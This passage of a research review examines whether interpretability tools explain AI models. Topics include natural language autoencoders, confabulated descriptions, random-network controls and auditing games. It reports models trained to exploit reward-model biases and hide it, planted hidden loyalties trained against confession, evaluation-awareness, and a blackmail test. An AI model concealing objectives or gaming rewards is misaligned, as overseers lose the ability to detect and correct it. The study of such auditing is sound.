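Codes have appeared in simpler settings. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) built stories and marketplace scenes from fill-in-the-blank templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the verbalizer filled some blanks with false words that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. Dingeto identified the false words' role by swapping in a reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. Changing the false words then made little difference to the reconstruction, while changing true ones still mattered.

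### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by intervention. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme.

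To check, the researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and took the difference $\Delta$ between the two resulting vectors. They then added it to the model's real activation at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}.$$

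When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The researchers also tried replacing the activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, when they used an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. The layer they used for Opus 4.6 may therefore not be where the plan has most influence, although the plan could also be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction could be too rough.

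An edit that puts "mouse" into the text might make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, odd answers became more common, more so than with a random vector. The effect depended on small details of the prompt, and the set-up didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

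### Useful and false

The description that mentioned the rabbit also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Such confabulations are common. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

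The researchers then deleted claims one at a time and measured the reconstruction error. Deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text raised it more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both differences were averages over noisy results, so the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, although training should favour true claims if they help reconstruction more.

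Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used the same recipe to train autoencoders for three other models, all open. As FVE rose, so did an index of unsupported claims and writing defects, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. They also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. Another language model judged that between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in these autoencoders' descriptions either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. Yet the same judge, reading only a description, picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

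One of their examples shows how a false description can be useful. The source text gives a singer's stage name and his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description says that his "actual full name is Kristopher Ellis" and then gives two other wrong names. This would mislead a reader about the singer, but a reconstructor can still use it to infer that the text is giving somebody's real name, which may be much of what the activation encodes.

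The score can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show that the best achievable loss for a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that could have led to that description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average is zero, so the loss is 2. A description that rules out north and south leaves east and west, whose average is also zero, and the loss is still 2. A description that leaves north and east would rule out just as many possibilities and bring the loss down to about 0.59. So equally informative descriptions can earn very different scores.

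Lek and colleagues propose a different reward, based on how well a description helps a network remove noise from an activation. Knowing that north and south are ruled out helps with that task. The share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted by the text fell from between 78 and 84 per cent to between 61 and 73 per cent, still a majority, and the descriptions remained about as useful.

### Finding the right state without explaining it

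Dingeto took a released autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B and replaced specific claims in its descriptions, one at a time, with false ones. The reconstruction score, rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect is 1, was 0.84. Only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 replacements had a detectable effect on it. The test misses many effects, so the true share is probably higher, but the score evidently depended much more on a description's general meaning than on its details.

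*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) compares two tasks that a person reading a description might face, using the reconstructor as a stand-in for the reader. The first is to identify which activation the description belongs to. The right description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. The second is to tell a true description from a rival that differs in one false claim. The true description won only 60.2 per cent of the time, in 35 comparisons with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is barely distinguishable from chance. The test covered one autoencoder, and only claims that anyone could check against the conversation. Claims about what the model is doing with the text could be harder to judge.

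Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that this weakness lies in the criterion itself. A description can contain enough information to identify an internal state without saying anything true about what the state does. They imagine a description saying that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the state's vector. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt vector.

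The main example comes from an earlier experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph suggested that the model first activated a component for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas component with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the Texas component did contribute to the answer as the graph suggested.

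That internal state could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Both phrases refer to Texas, but only the first explains how the model got from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor recovers only what the two phrases have in common, they get the same score. Šekrst and Geld admit that this is an idealisation, since a real activation contains much more than Texas and the two phrases wouldn't reconstruct it equally well. But the difference in score would then come from how closely the reconstructor matched the activation using each phrase. A false description, such as "Texas, because the user seems to live there", could produce the closest match.

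They interpret the claim-deletion results the same way. Related false claims help more than unrelated ones because they point to roughly the right region, and true claims help most because on average they point closest to it. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claims about the model's reasoning.

"The model plans to end on 'rabbit'" is a claim about what a state does, and editing it changed the rhyme. Šekrst and Geld argue that the steering tested this claim and the reconstruction score didn't. That seems right, so their objection applies only to the score as evidence and leaves open how many of the descriptions are true. They also suggest using the reconstructor to test descriptions. A researcher could edit the part of a description about what a state does and see whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it doesn't, the score never supported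 that part. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the description implies.

### What the developers checked by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good reconstruction as proof. They warn that the verbalizer, itself a language model, may infer things the activation doesn't contain. They recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes, forming hypotheses from them and testing those with other methods.

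In one case, Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on that, and an attribution graph supported this. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to Russian well before any obvious clue in the message, so the researchers suspected faulty training data. They later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

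It was harder to check whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. The researchers compared test transcripts with ordinary use, steered the model towards and away from such suspicion, and rewrote test questions to look more realistic. Signs of suspicion in the descriptions rose and fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would have passed the same checks. They add that independent evidence is scarcest for hidden aims and deception, which people most want to detect. Auditors using the method have uncovered a planted motive, but in that case the researchers already knew the answer.

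### Starting from false summaries

During the warm start, the verbalizer learns what to write from Claude's guesses. Lek and colleagues cite a July 2026 study in which Zhang and Turner changed those guesses and trained autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B on the changed versions.

Some changes didn't last. When every summary ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 12 per cent of reinforcement learning. Praise of Carthage spread throughout the summaries took a little longer to fade. Descriptions have a length limit, and words that are the same for every activation take up space without improving the reconstruction.

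False content was much more durable. Zhang and Turner asked Claude for summaries made up entirely of false statements related to the text. For a notice about a workshop on Latin American textile pictures, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. Another Claude model later judged how many of the autoencoders' claims were true of the text.

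| | Ordinary summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders finished with almost the same score, although one made true claims roughly eleven times as often as the other. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary autoencoder's claims true less often, even as its score rose.

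This may be partly because Claude nearly always quoted the last words of a text correctly, even in the false summaries. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the closing paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. The falsehoods may also have been informative. If texts about crafts tend to produce claims about fishing villages, the reconstructor can learn the association.

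Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and Zhang and Turner used less training data than Anthropic. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was much more truthful. According to figures they cite, 64 per cent of its claims about themes were true, as were 28 per cent of those about named people and things and 24 per cent of those about details. Yet its FVE was only 0.61. The models and judges differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the autoencoder with the higher score was the less truthful one.

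### What a low score could mean

A low FVE can reflect an undertrained translator rather than an activation that is hard to translate. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the translator scored 0.38 before reinforcement learning and 0.71 after a day and a half of training on 16 powerful chips. Gemma itself did not change during that time, so the improvement came from the translator.

| Possible reason for a low score | What would point to it |
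|---|---|
| Too little training | The score keeps rising as training continues. |
| A weak reconstructor | A stronger one recovers more from the same descriptions. |
| Descriptions that are too short | A higher length limit raises the score. |
| A poor choice of layer | The same recipe works better at another layer. |
| Content with no English rendering | The score stays low after all these changes. |

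Only the last row concerns alien concepts, and it applies only when the other explanations have failed. Even then, people may be able to understand content that a verbalizer can't express. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes them misbehave. A model may be unable to state its trigger even though other techniques can detect it, and the trigger might be an ordinary phrase.

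A missing fact in a description is a separate problem from a low score. Dingeto distinguishes facts the activation doesn't contain from facts it contains but the verbalizer omits or gets wrong. In the marketplace scenes, a probe could recover some facts 55 to 72 per cent of the time, while the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15 to 26 per cent of the time. A probe can therefore show that the verbalizer omitted or misstated a fact, but only if someone already knows which fact to look for, and nobody would know that for an alien concept.

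A high score doesn't rule out alien concepts either. In one of Dingeto's runs, the private code used a blank whose content the model hadn't yet processed, so the words in that blank could not have described anything in the activation. A verbalizer could likewise attach a familiar English phrase to a concept that no human has. The reconstructor would learn to link the phrase to that concept and the score would go up, but a reader would take the phrase in its usual sense.

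### What a high score leaves out

Training a classifier minimises the risk $R_P$, which compares the model's output with the correct answer $Y$. The autoencoder's loss compares an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, without using $Y$. This loss is calculated the same way whether the model uses the activation to diagnose pneumonia or to recognise a hospital.

Suppose the radiologist's classifier were a language model that could also read scans, and that its autoencoder had an FVE of 0.8. The classifier relies on scanner noise from a hospital where most patients have pneumonia. The verbalizer might write "scan from the second hospital", which would expose the shortcut, or it might write "dense patch in the lower left lung". If most scans with such patches came from that hospital, the reconstructor could produce nearly the same activation from either phrase. Both descriptions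 would then score about equally well, and the radiologist would have to remove the noise from the scan, or cover the patch, to find out which was true.

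## How often does a translator miss or invent an explanation?

The radiologist can't interpret her blank result without knowing how often her heat-map tool fails on each kind of model. A readable result would also be hard to interpret, because the tool might describe things the model doesn't do. Researchers measure how often a translator like this one invents explanations by running it on networks in which there is nothing to explain. They measure how often it misses explanations by planting a mechanism in a network and checking whether the translator finds it.

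### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested a great many spots without allowing for chance matches. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from machine learning, in which researchers analysed a network that they knew contained no relevant mechanism and still got an explanation. They usually used a network with random weights, which has the same architecture as a trained network but has learned nothing.

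Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on dictionary methods, which break a model's activations into components for a language model to label. They trained dictionaries on Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of those models with random weights. To score a label, they gave it to a language model along with passages in which some words were marked. The language model had to pick out the passages where the marked words activated the component.

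In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models the random versions scored lower. When the researchers replaced every word with fresh random noise, scores fell to nearly chance, which shows that the scoring method could give a bad result.

A random network still receives the same input each time a given word appears, so a dictionary can find components that respond to single words. Heap and colleagues found that components from random networks tended to be active on only one or a few different words. In the trained models, components in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The label scores didn't reflect this difference.

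A label such as "active on the word 'cat'" can therefore correctly describe part of a random network. But a high average score isn't evidence that the network has learned something, or that the labels explain how it does its task. Dictionaries may still find something of interest in trained models; Heap and colleagues claim only that these scores can't show that they do.

Random networks also provide a fair baseline for probes, the small classifiers that researchers train on activations. Instead of comparing a probe with guessing, they can train the same probe on $B$ random versions of the network and calculate

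$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1},$$

where $T$ is the probe's score on the trained network and $T_b$ its score on random version $b$. If none of 100 random versions matches the trained network, $\hat p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such comparisons, two of them on the language model BERT.

| What the probe looks for | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random versions |
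|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | Better at every layer | Not distinguishable at any layer |
| Parts of speech (BERT) | Better | Better only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of named places (Pythia) | Far better | Better in the final layers |

Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the words and remains after they pass through random layers. A probe can read it even though those layers have computed nothing useful. The comparison shows only that training isn't needed to explain the probe's success, and the other layers of BERT may also contain the information.

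The radiologist could run a similar test by scrambling her classifier's weights and running the heat-map tool again. When researchers did this to other networks, some of the heat maps remained plausible. If her heat maps hardly changed, they would be little evidence of what the classifier had learned.

### When several explanations fit

Testing a translator on random networks catches only some of the explanations it invents. A trained network can have several incompatible explanations that all pass the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls an interpretability task identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations fits best, and argues that most common tasks are not.

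Its worked example is a network with two internal units, $A$ and $B$, that both copy the input. The output is on if either unit is on:

$$Y = A \lor B.$$

In the radiologist's classifier, $A$ might respond to cloudy patches and $B$ to the hospital, and the two might agree on every available scan. Researchers often test a circuit by switching off everything outside it. With $B$ off, $A$ still produces the right diagnosis, so an explanation that mentions only the patches passes this test. So does one that mentions only the hospital, and so does one that mentions both.

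Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works, but here that rule discards the only complete account and leaves the other two tied. More scans of the same sort wouldn't help. Forcing $B$ on in a scan of a healthy patient does help, because the classifier then reports pneumonia, which nobody would expect from the account that mentions only the patch. This example is easy because someone already knew about $B$. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, and the paper recommends reporting all those that still fit rather than picking one.

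Interventions can also mislead if researchers have too much freedom in matching an explanation to a network. Suppose the proposed explanation is an algorithm with a few intermediate steps. To test it, researchers look for a reversible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, that converts the activations $h$ into a list of numbers in which certain entries stand for a given step. They replace those entries with their values from another input, convert the list back to activations with $\phi^{-1}$, and run the rest of the network. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network then gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

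Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that does the task. The proof needs fairly weak assumptions, chiefly that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that, for any given output, each layer has some setting that would produce it. Under those conditions, $\phi$ can in effect do the computation itself, by reading the input from the activations and writing back whatever makes the network give the predicted answer.

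Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task they are tested on. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The candidate algorithm tracks the order of the names. With a flexible $\phi$, it fitted Pythia models with random weights perfectly. It also fitted small trained models that fail at the task, although less well. When $\phi$ had to be linear, the fit became nearly perfect only after the model had learned the task.

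The theorem shows that a suitable $\phi$ exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it with limited data. For one algorithm on a different task, accuracy never rose much above 50 per cent, apparently because the trained $\phi$ was too small. The researchers measured accuracy on held-out inputs, so the successful maps hadn't simply memorised their training examples.

Restricting researchers to linear maps makes them less likely to invent an explanation. It also makes them more likely to miss one, because there is good evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance the two risks. Doctors face the same trade-off when they choose a threshold for a blood test, but they can check the threshold against patients whose diagnosis they know.

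### Does the description come from the model?

A translator that writes prose can also invent explanations from its own knowledge, because it is a language model. Given the activation for a sentence about Paris, it might write about France because the activation encodes information about France, or only because it learned in training that Paris is in France.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* They call information privileged if it comes from inside the target model and not merely from the model's input. They found that describers could do well on the usual benchmarks without access to the target's internals. In controlled experiments where the target and the describer knew different things, the descriptions often reflected the describer's knowledge. This work predates natural language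 autoencoders, so it doesn't measure how often those autoencoders make the same mistake.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks to show that those autoencoders' descriptions became more informative during training. But they acknowledge that a language model given the full input text would probably score highly on all five. The tasks can therefore show that one autoencoder is better than another, but not that either reveals anything a reader couldn't get from the text.

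Asking a translator a direct question seems to make the problem worse. The same team trained models to answer questions about an activation. Rewording a question could shift their scores by 10 per cent. When applied to an exchange about bypassing electronic locks, one of these models produced an invented story about memorable brand names. A question suggests what sort of answer would be plausible, so a fluent answer to it is weaker evidence than an unprompted statement on the same subject.

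The team did estimate a false-alarm rate for one kind of claim, that Claude Opus 4.6 privately suspected it was being tested. They counted a transcript as positive if any of 50 randomly chosen descriptions mentioned this suspicion. Two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work were positive, and both were conversations about designing tests. The researchers treated this 4 per cent as a rough noise floor. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 sets of test transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. But two cases in 50 are too few for a precise floor. The true rate could easily be 10 per cent, so results just above 5 per cent are weak evidence that the model suspected a test.

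In the same study, a test gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail. Claude sometimes wrote openly that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions mentioned this less often than Claude did. Sampling only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand explains part of the shortfall, but even descriptions of tokens right beside Claude's remark didn't mention it.

### Planted circuits and hidden motives

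Misses are easier to count when researchers have built the mechanism themselves. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For *InterpBench* (2024), Gupta and colleagues trained transformers to follow a chosen algorithm internally, while preventing parts outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. These networks look more like ordinary trained ones than Tracr's do. In both cases, researchers can count the parts of the circuit that a tool leaves out and the parts it wrongly adds.

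Auditing games apply the idea to larger models. One team gives a language model a hidden objective, and others try to discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 biases, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

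Three of four teams that investigated the model without knowing its objective found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data. The other three had that access and used several methods, including searches of the training data, so the result doesn't give a success rate for any one translator.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closer to isolating the translator. They had an AI agent investigate the same model repeatedly with different sets of tools. A report counted as a success only if it established that the model knew its odd behaviour exploited documented errors in reward models. Agents that could talk to the model and read autoencoder descriptions sometimes succeeded without any training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found descriptions that mentioned known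 biases of reward models.

Dictionaries didn't reliably help. They contained components for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the biases. The researchers had trained both translators on general text without the invented documents, but the autoencoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, which had been trained on those documents. Part of the autoencoder's advantage may come from that training.

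Agents often found the invented documents almost at once when they could search only the collection that contained them, and the autoencoder didn't help. They did worse when they could also search the data from later training, because they spent most of their time on that data. A low success rate can therefore depend on where the investigator searches as well as on the translator's output.

The success rates are probably also partly due to knowledge that a real auditor wouldn't have. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already located a component for reward-model bias. At a later layer, descriptions mentioned some of the model's individual biases but never the concept behind them. An auditor who chose the later layer would have missed the objective and would have had no way to know it.

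*AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that it doesn't admit to when asked. An AI agent investigates the models with different tools. Some tools that did well in isolation didn't improve the agent's results. The agent did best with tools that work only through conversation, especially ones that use another model to generate varied prompts. A translator's miss rate is therefore not enough to predict how often an investigation will fail.

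Tests on planted models also measure only how often investigators miss a hidden objective. If every model in a game has a hidden objective, an investigator who always reports one will never miss. To find out how often a tool leads investigators to report an objective that isn't there, researchers have to include some models with nothing planted in them and not tell the investigators which ones those are.

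### Which part of the tool failed?

A bad result from a dictionary method could come from any of its parts. The dictionary may have split the activations badly, or the language model that writes the labels may have missed a pattern. A single score for the final label does not distinguish between these faults. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps researchers separate them.

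Three language models each write an explanation for every component, and three different measures score the explanations. Nobody knows the correct explanations, so the system uses agreement as a substitute, much as social scientists compare the judgements of several people who have coded the same interview. A researcher then works through the components in three stages:

1. She compares similar components to see whether the dictionary has divided one concept between them arbitrarily. For example, two components may each respond to some mathematical terms, with no reason for the division.
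2. She reads the passages that activate a component and checks whether the explanations capture what they have in common.
3. If the explanations don't, she decides why. The labelling models may have missed a pattern in spelling or in the subject matter. If the passages have nothing in common, the fault lies with the dictionary.

Nobody could label all 16,384 components in the case study by hand, so the system trains classifiers on the researcher's decisions and applies them to the remaining components. For hand labeling, it recommends representative components first, then borderline ones, then ones on which the classifiers disagree. Three experts took part in the case study.

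Agreement between language models is a weak substitute for correct answers, because models with similar training may make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues recognise this, so they also use several scoring measures, but those rely on language models too. Measuring the error rate of the diagnosis would require testing it on components with planted faults.

The scheme also has no category for an alien concept, meaning a real pattern that people have no concept for. If a component responded to such a pattern, the passages would appear to have nothing in common, and the researcher would classify the component as noise and blame the dictionary. That default is sensible for someone who wants to improve a dictionary, but the radiologist is asking whether the component responds to a real pattern or only to noise, and the default assumes it is noise.

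### The reader's share of the errors

Even a perfect translation fails if its reader misunderstands it. MIT News (2023) describes an experiment at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in which participants had to decide whether a robot that followed a given plan would always win at capture the flag. Each plan was a formal specification of exactly what the robot would do, so nothing in it was false or vague.

Participants were right about 45 per cent of the time. It made little difference whether they saw the rules as logical formulas, in words closer to ordinary English, or as a decision tree, which many researchers consider easy to read. People with training in formal methods did only slightly better than novices but were much more confident. Participants tended to approve plans that could lose. The rules were no longer than a paragraph, far shorter than those of any real system.

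Hosea Siu, one of the researchers, pointed out that even experts in formal methods don't normally check specifications in this way. The task may also have been harder than spotting a corner label on a heat map. The result still matters for counting a translator's errors. If a translator exposes the shortcut in 80 per cent of specious models but readers notice it only half the time, together they catch 40 per cent. Because the participants erred more often towards approval, readers' mistakes may not cancel out over many models.

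### A test without an answer key

Researchers who want to translate whale calls have no planted models and nobody to ask. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a test that needs neither. The translator translates each turn of a conversation without seeing the others. A judge then compares the translated turns in their original order with the same turns shuffled, and picks the version that makes more sense.

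A translator that ignores the sound and makes up a fluent sentence for each turn has no way to connect the sentences, so the judge would prefer the original order only about half the time. If the translations carry over some of the meaning, the original order should win more often. The researchers tried the test on human languages with little available data and on constructed languages, for which they had correct translations, and the test's results agreed well with standard scores.

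The test detects invention better than it detects consistent error. If a translator always wrote "shark" for "squid", the conversation would still make more sense in order than out of order. And if whales repeated unrelated calls, a perfect translation would fail the test.

This test also suits natural language autoencoders, because the verbalizer receives one activation at a time. If its descriptions of successive tokens made no more sense in order than shuffled, they would probably contain little information from the activations. Passing the test would show less, because the input text has an order too. Descriptions that only paraphrased the text could pass without revealing anything about how the model used it.

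### Are planted models too easy?

Error rates from planted models are useful only if they carry over to natural ones, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. The model in the auditing game of Marks and colleagues was trained on documents that described its objective in plain English, so a translator only had to recover an idea that somebody had already put into words. A classifier that learns a shortcut from scans has no such description in its training data. *AuditBench* found that models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples, which supports this concern.

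Researchers can make planted behaviors harder to find. *AuditBench* varies the training method, and models with stronger training against confessing were harder to audit. In that respect a planted model may even be harder to audit than a natural one, since nobody trains an X-ray classifier to conceal that it reads a label. Failures on easy plants are also informative. If a tool misses a simple planted shortcut, the radiologist has little reason to rule out a subtle one just because the tool finds nothing.

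Researchers can also check a translator against natural faults that somebody later confirms. For example, autoencoder descriptions led researchers to faulty Russian training data. Such cases show that a translator can work outside a game, but they don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many faults it missed.

The radiologist could test her tool on a specious model by adding a faint, known noise pattern to the pneumonia scans, training a classifier on them and checking whether the tool reveals the pattern. A genuine model with an alien concept is harder to build, because whoever plants a mechanism has to understand it. The nearest substitute may be to train a classifier to rely on a sign of disease that only a few specialists know, then ask other doctors to read the translator's output. That would show how often translation fails when readers lack a concept, although the specialists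 could still explain this one in words.

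## Which tests of behaviour separate the two without an explanation?

The radiologist can also test the model's behaviour without her heat-map tool. When cues unrelated to the task change, a genuine model keeps giving right answers, while a specious model goes wrong only if the change affects the cue it relies on. Suppose there are three versions of her classifier. The first responds to an unfamiliar lung texture that accompanies pneumonia everywhere, the second to the hospital's label in the corner of the image, and the third to faint image noise from the portable scanner. Staff bring this scanner to patients too ill to move, who have pneumonia more often than other patients.

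| Test | Lung texture (genuine) | Corner label (specious) | Portable-scanner noise (specious) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hospital, same portable scanner | Works | Fails | Works |
| New hospital, other scanners | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Same scan with the label covered | Same verdict | Verdict may change | Same verdict |
| Same patient on a fixed and a portable scanner | Same verdict | Same verdict | Verdict may change |
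| Same scan turned by two degrees | Same verdict | Same verdict | Same verdict |

Only the test at the hospital with other scanners distinguishes the genuine version from both specious ones, and the radiologist wouldn't know beforehand to vary the scanner.

### Data from somewhere else

Data from a new hospital differ from the training data in many ways at once, including in cues that nobody has thought of. This is the main advantage of testing on new data, and researchers used such tests to find the flaws in the pneumonia and COVID-19 classifiers. But with so many differences, a drop in accuracy doesn't show which cue was responsible.

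The same kind of test has exposed shortcuts in language models. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, recall that popular datasets for this task let models find the right answer from only one of the two sentences. Models trained on such data did badly on later test sets that required attention to grammar. For example, "the nurse helped the porter" doesn't follow from "the nurse was helped by the porter", although the two sentences share nearly all their words.

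Passing is weaker evidence when the new data resemble the old in a relevant way, as with the portable scanner. A genuine model can also appear to fail. Suppose the radiologist's model is genuine, and at every hospital it catches 90 per cent of pneumonia cases and clears 90 per cent of the other patients. Its alarms are correct 79 per cent of the time at a hospital where 30 per cent of patients have pneumonia, but only 8 per cent of the time where 1 per cent have it. The model does the same thing in both places, but a doctor at the second hospital might well conclude that it's broken.

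She should therefore choose a measure that doesn't depend on how common the disease is, and check that the new hospital's doctors define pneumonia the same way hers do. She also has to decide where she will rely on the model. A model that fails on children's scans can still be genuine if nobody will use it on children.

### Pairs that differ in one respect

If she suspects a particular cue, she can change only that cue and compare the verdicts before and after. For example, she might cover the corner label or paste in another hospital's. Because the rest of the scan stays the same, a changed verdict shows that the label mattered for that scan. Researchers did this when they swapped markers between COVID-19 scans.

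Pairs are useful because a model doesn't always use a shortcut that is available in the data. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Srikanth and Rudinger, who found that models trained on both sentences of an inference problem didn't necessarily use a cue found in just one of them. To check a given model, a researcher could keep the sentence that contains the cue and rewrite the other so that the right answer changes. A model that relies on the cue will give the same answer as before.

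She needs some pairs of scans in which the verdict should stay the same and some in which it should change, because a model that calls every scan healthy would pass all of the first kind.

If a tester covers the label on a scan and the classifier's verdict doesn't change, the classifier may still be relying on another cue, such as scanner noise. Edits can also leave traces that affect a genuine model. To test for cues she can't edit or hasn't thought of, she could use natural pairs, such as scans of one patient taken on two machines within an hour. These scans reflect every difference in how the machines produce images, including differences no one has identified.

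### Deleting reasoning that nobody can read

Language models that write out their reasoning sometimes produce passages that no reader can follow. Such a passage might be a private shorthand that helps the model, or it might be useless. To test this, a researcher can delete the unreadable part, have the model answer from what is left, and see whether accuracy falls.

If accuracy falls when an unreadable passage is deleted from a model's reasoning, that suggests the passage helped, but deleting text also shortens the reasoning and breaks its flow, which could lower accuracy too. A fair comparison would delete equally long readable passages from other answers, or replace the unreadable passage with one from a different problem. If accuracy doesn't fall, the passage may have been useless, or the model may have worked out the answer again without it. Even a clear fall wouldn't show that the model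 was genuine rather than specious, because a passage can help a model exploit a shortcut.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) separates two properties that such tests can confuse. Reasoning is causally important if the model uses it to reach the answer. It is verifiable if its important steps are explicit and reliable enough to lead an outside checker to the same answer. An unreadable passage could be causally important without being verifiable. The paper concludes that rewarding a model only for correct final answers, a common way of training reasoning models, does not ensure either property.

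### Checking answers that nobody knows

The tests so far mostly need correct answers to compare with, and those can be expensive. Metamorphic tests avoid this by checking how a program's outputs relate to one another. A programmer who has no independent value for the sine of 1.3 can still use the rule

$$\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$$

and run the program on both sides. If the results differ by more than rounding error, at least one is wrong.

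For the X-ray classifier, turning a scan by two degrees shouldn't change the verdict, and adding a realistic cloudy patch to a lung shouldn't lower the probability of pneumonia. The radiologist can check such relations on thousands of scans that nobody has diagnosed. A real example comes from chemistry, where a molecule can be written in several equivalent notations. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 study in which language models made different predictions for the same molecule depending on the notation.

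A violation shows that something is wrong, provided that the relation really holds. Mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, so a model might reasonably treat the mirrored scan differently. A pass is weaker evidence, because a model's answers can be consistent and still wrong. The portable-scanner classifier classifies a tilted scan the same way as before because tilting leaves the noise in place.

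### Searching for the input that breaks the model

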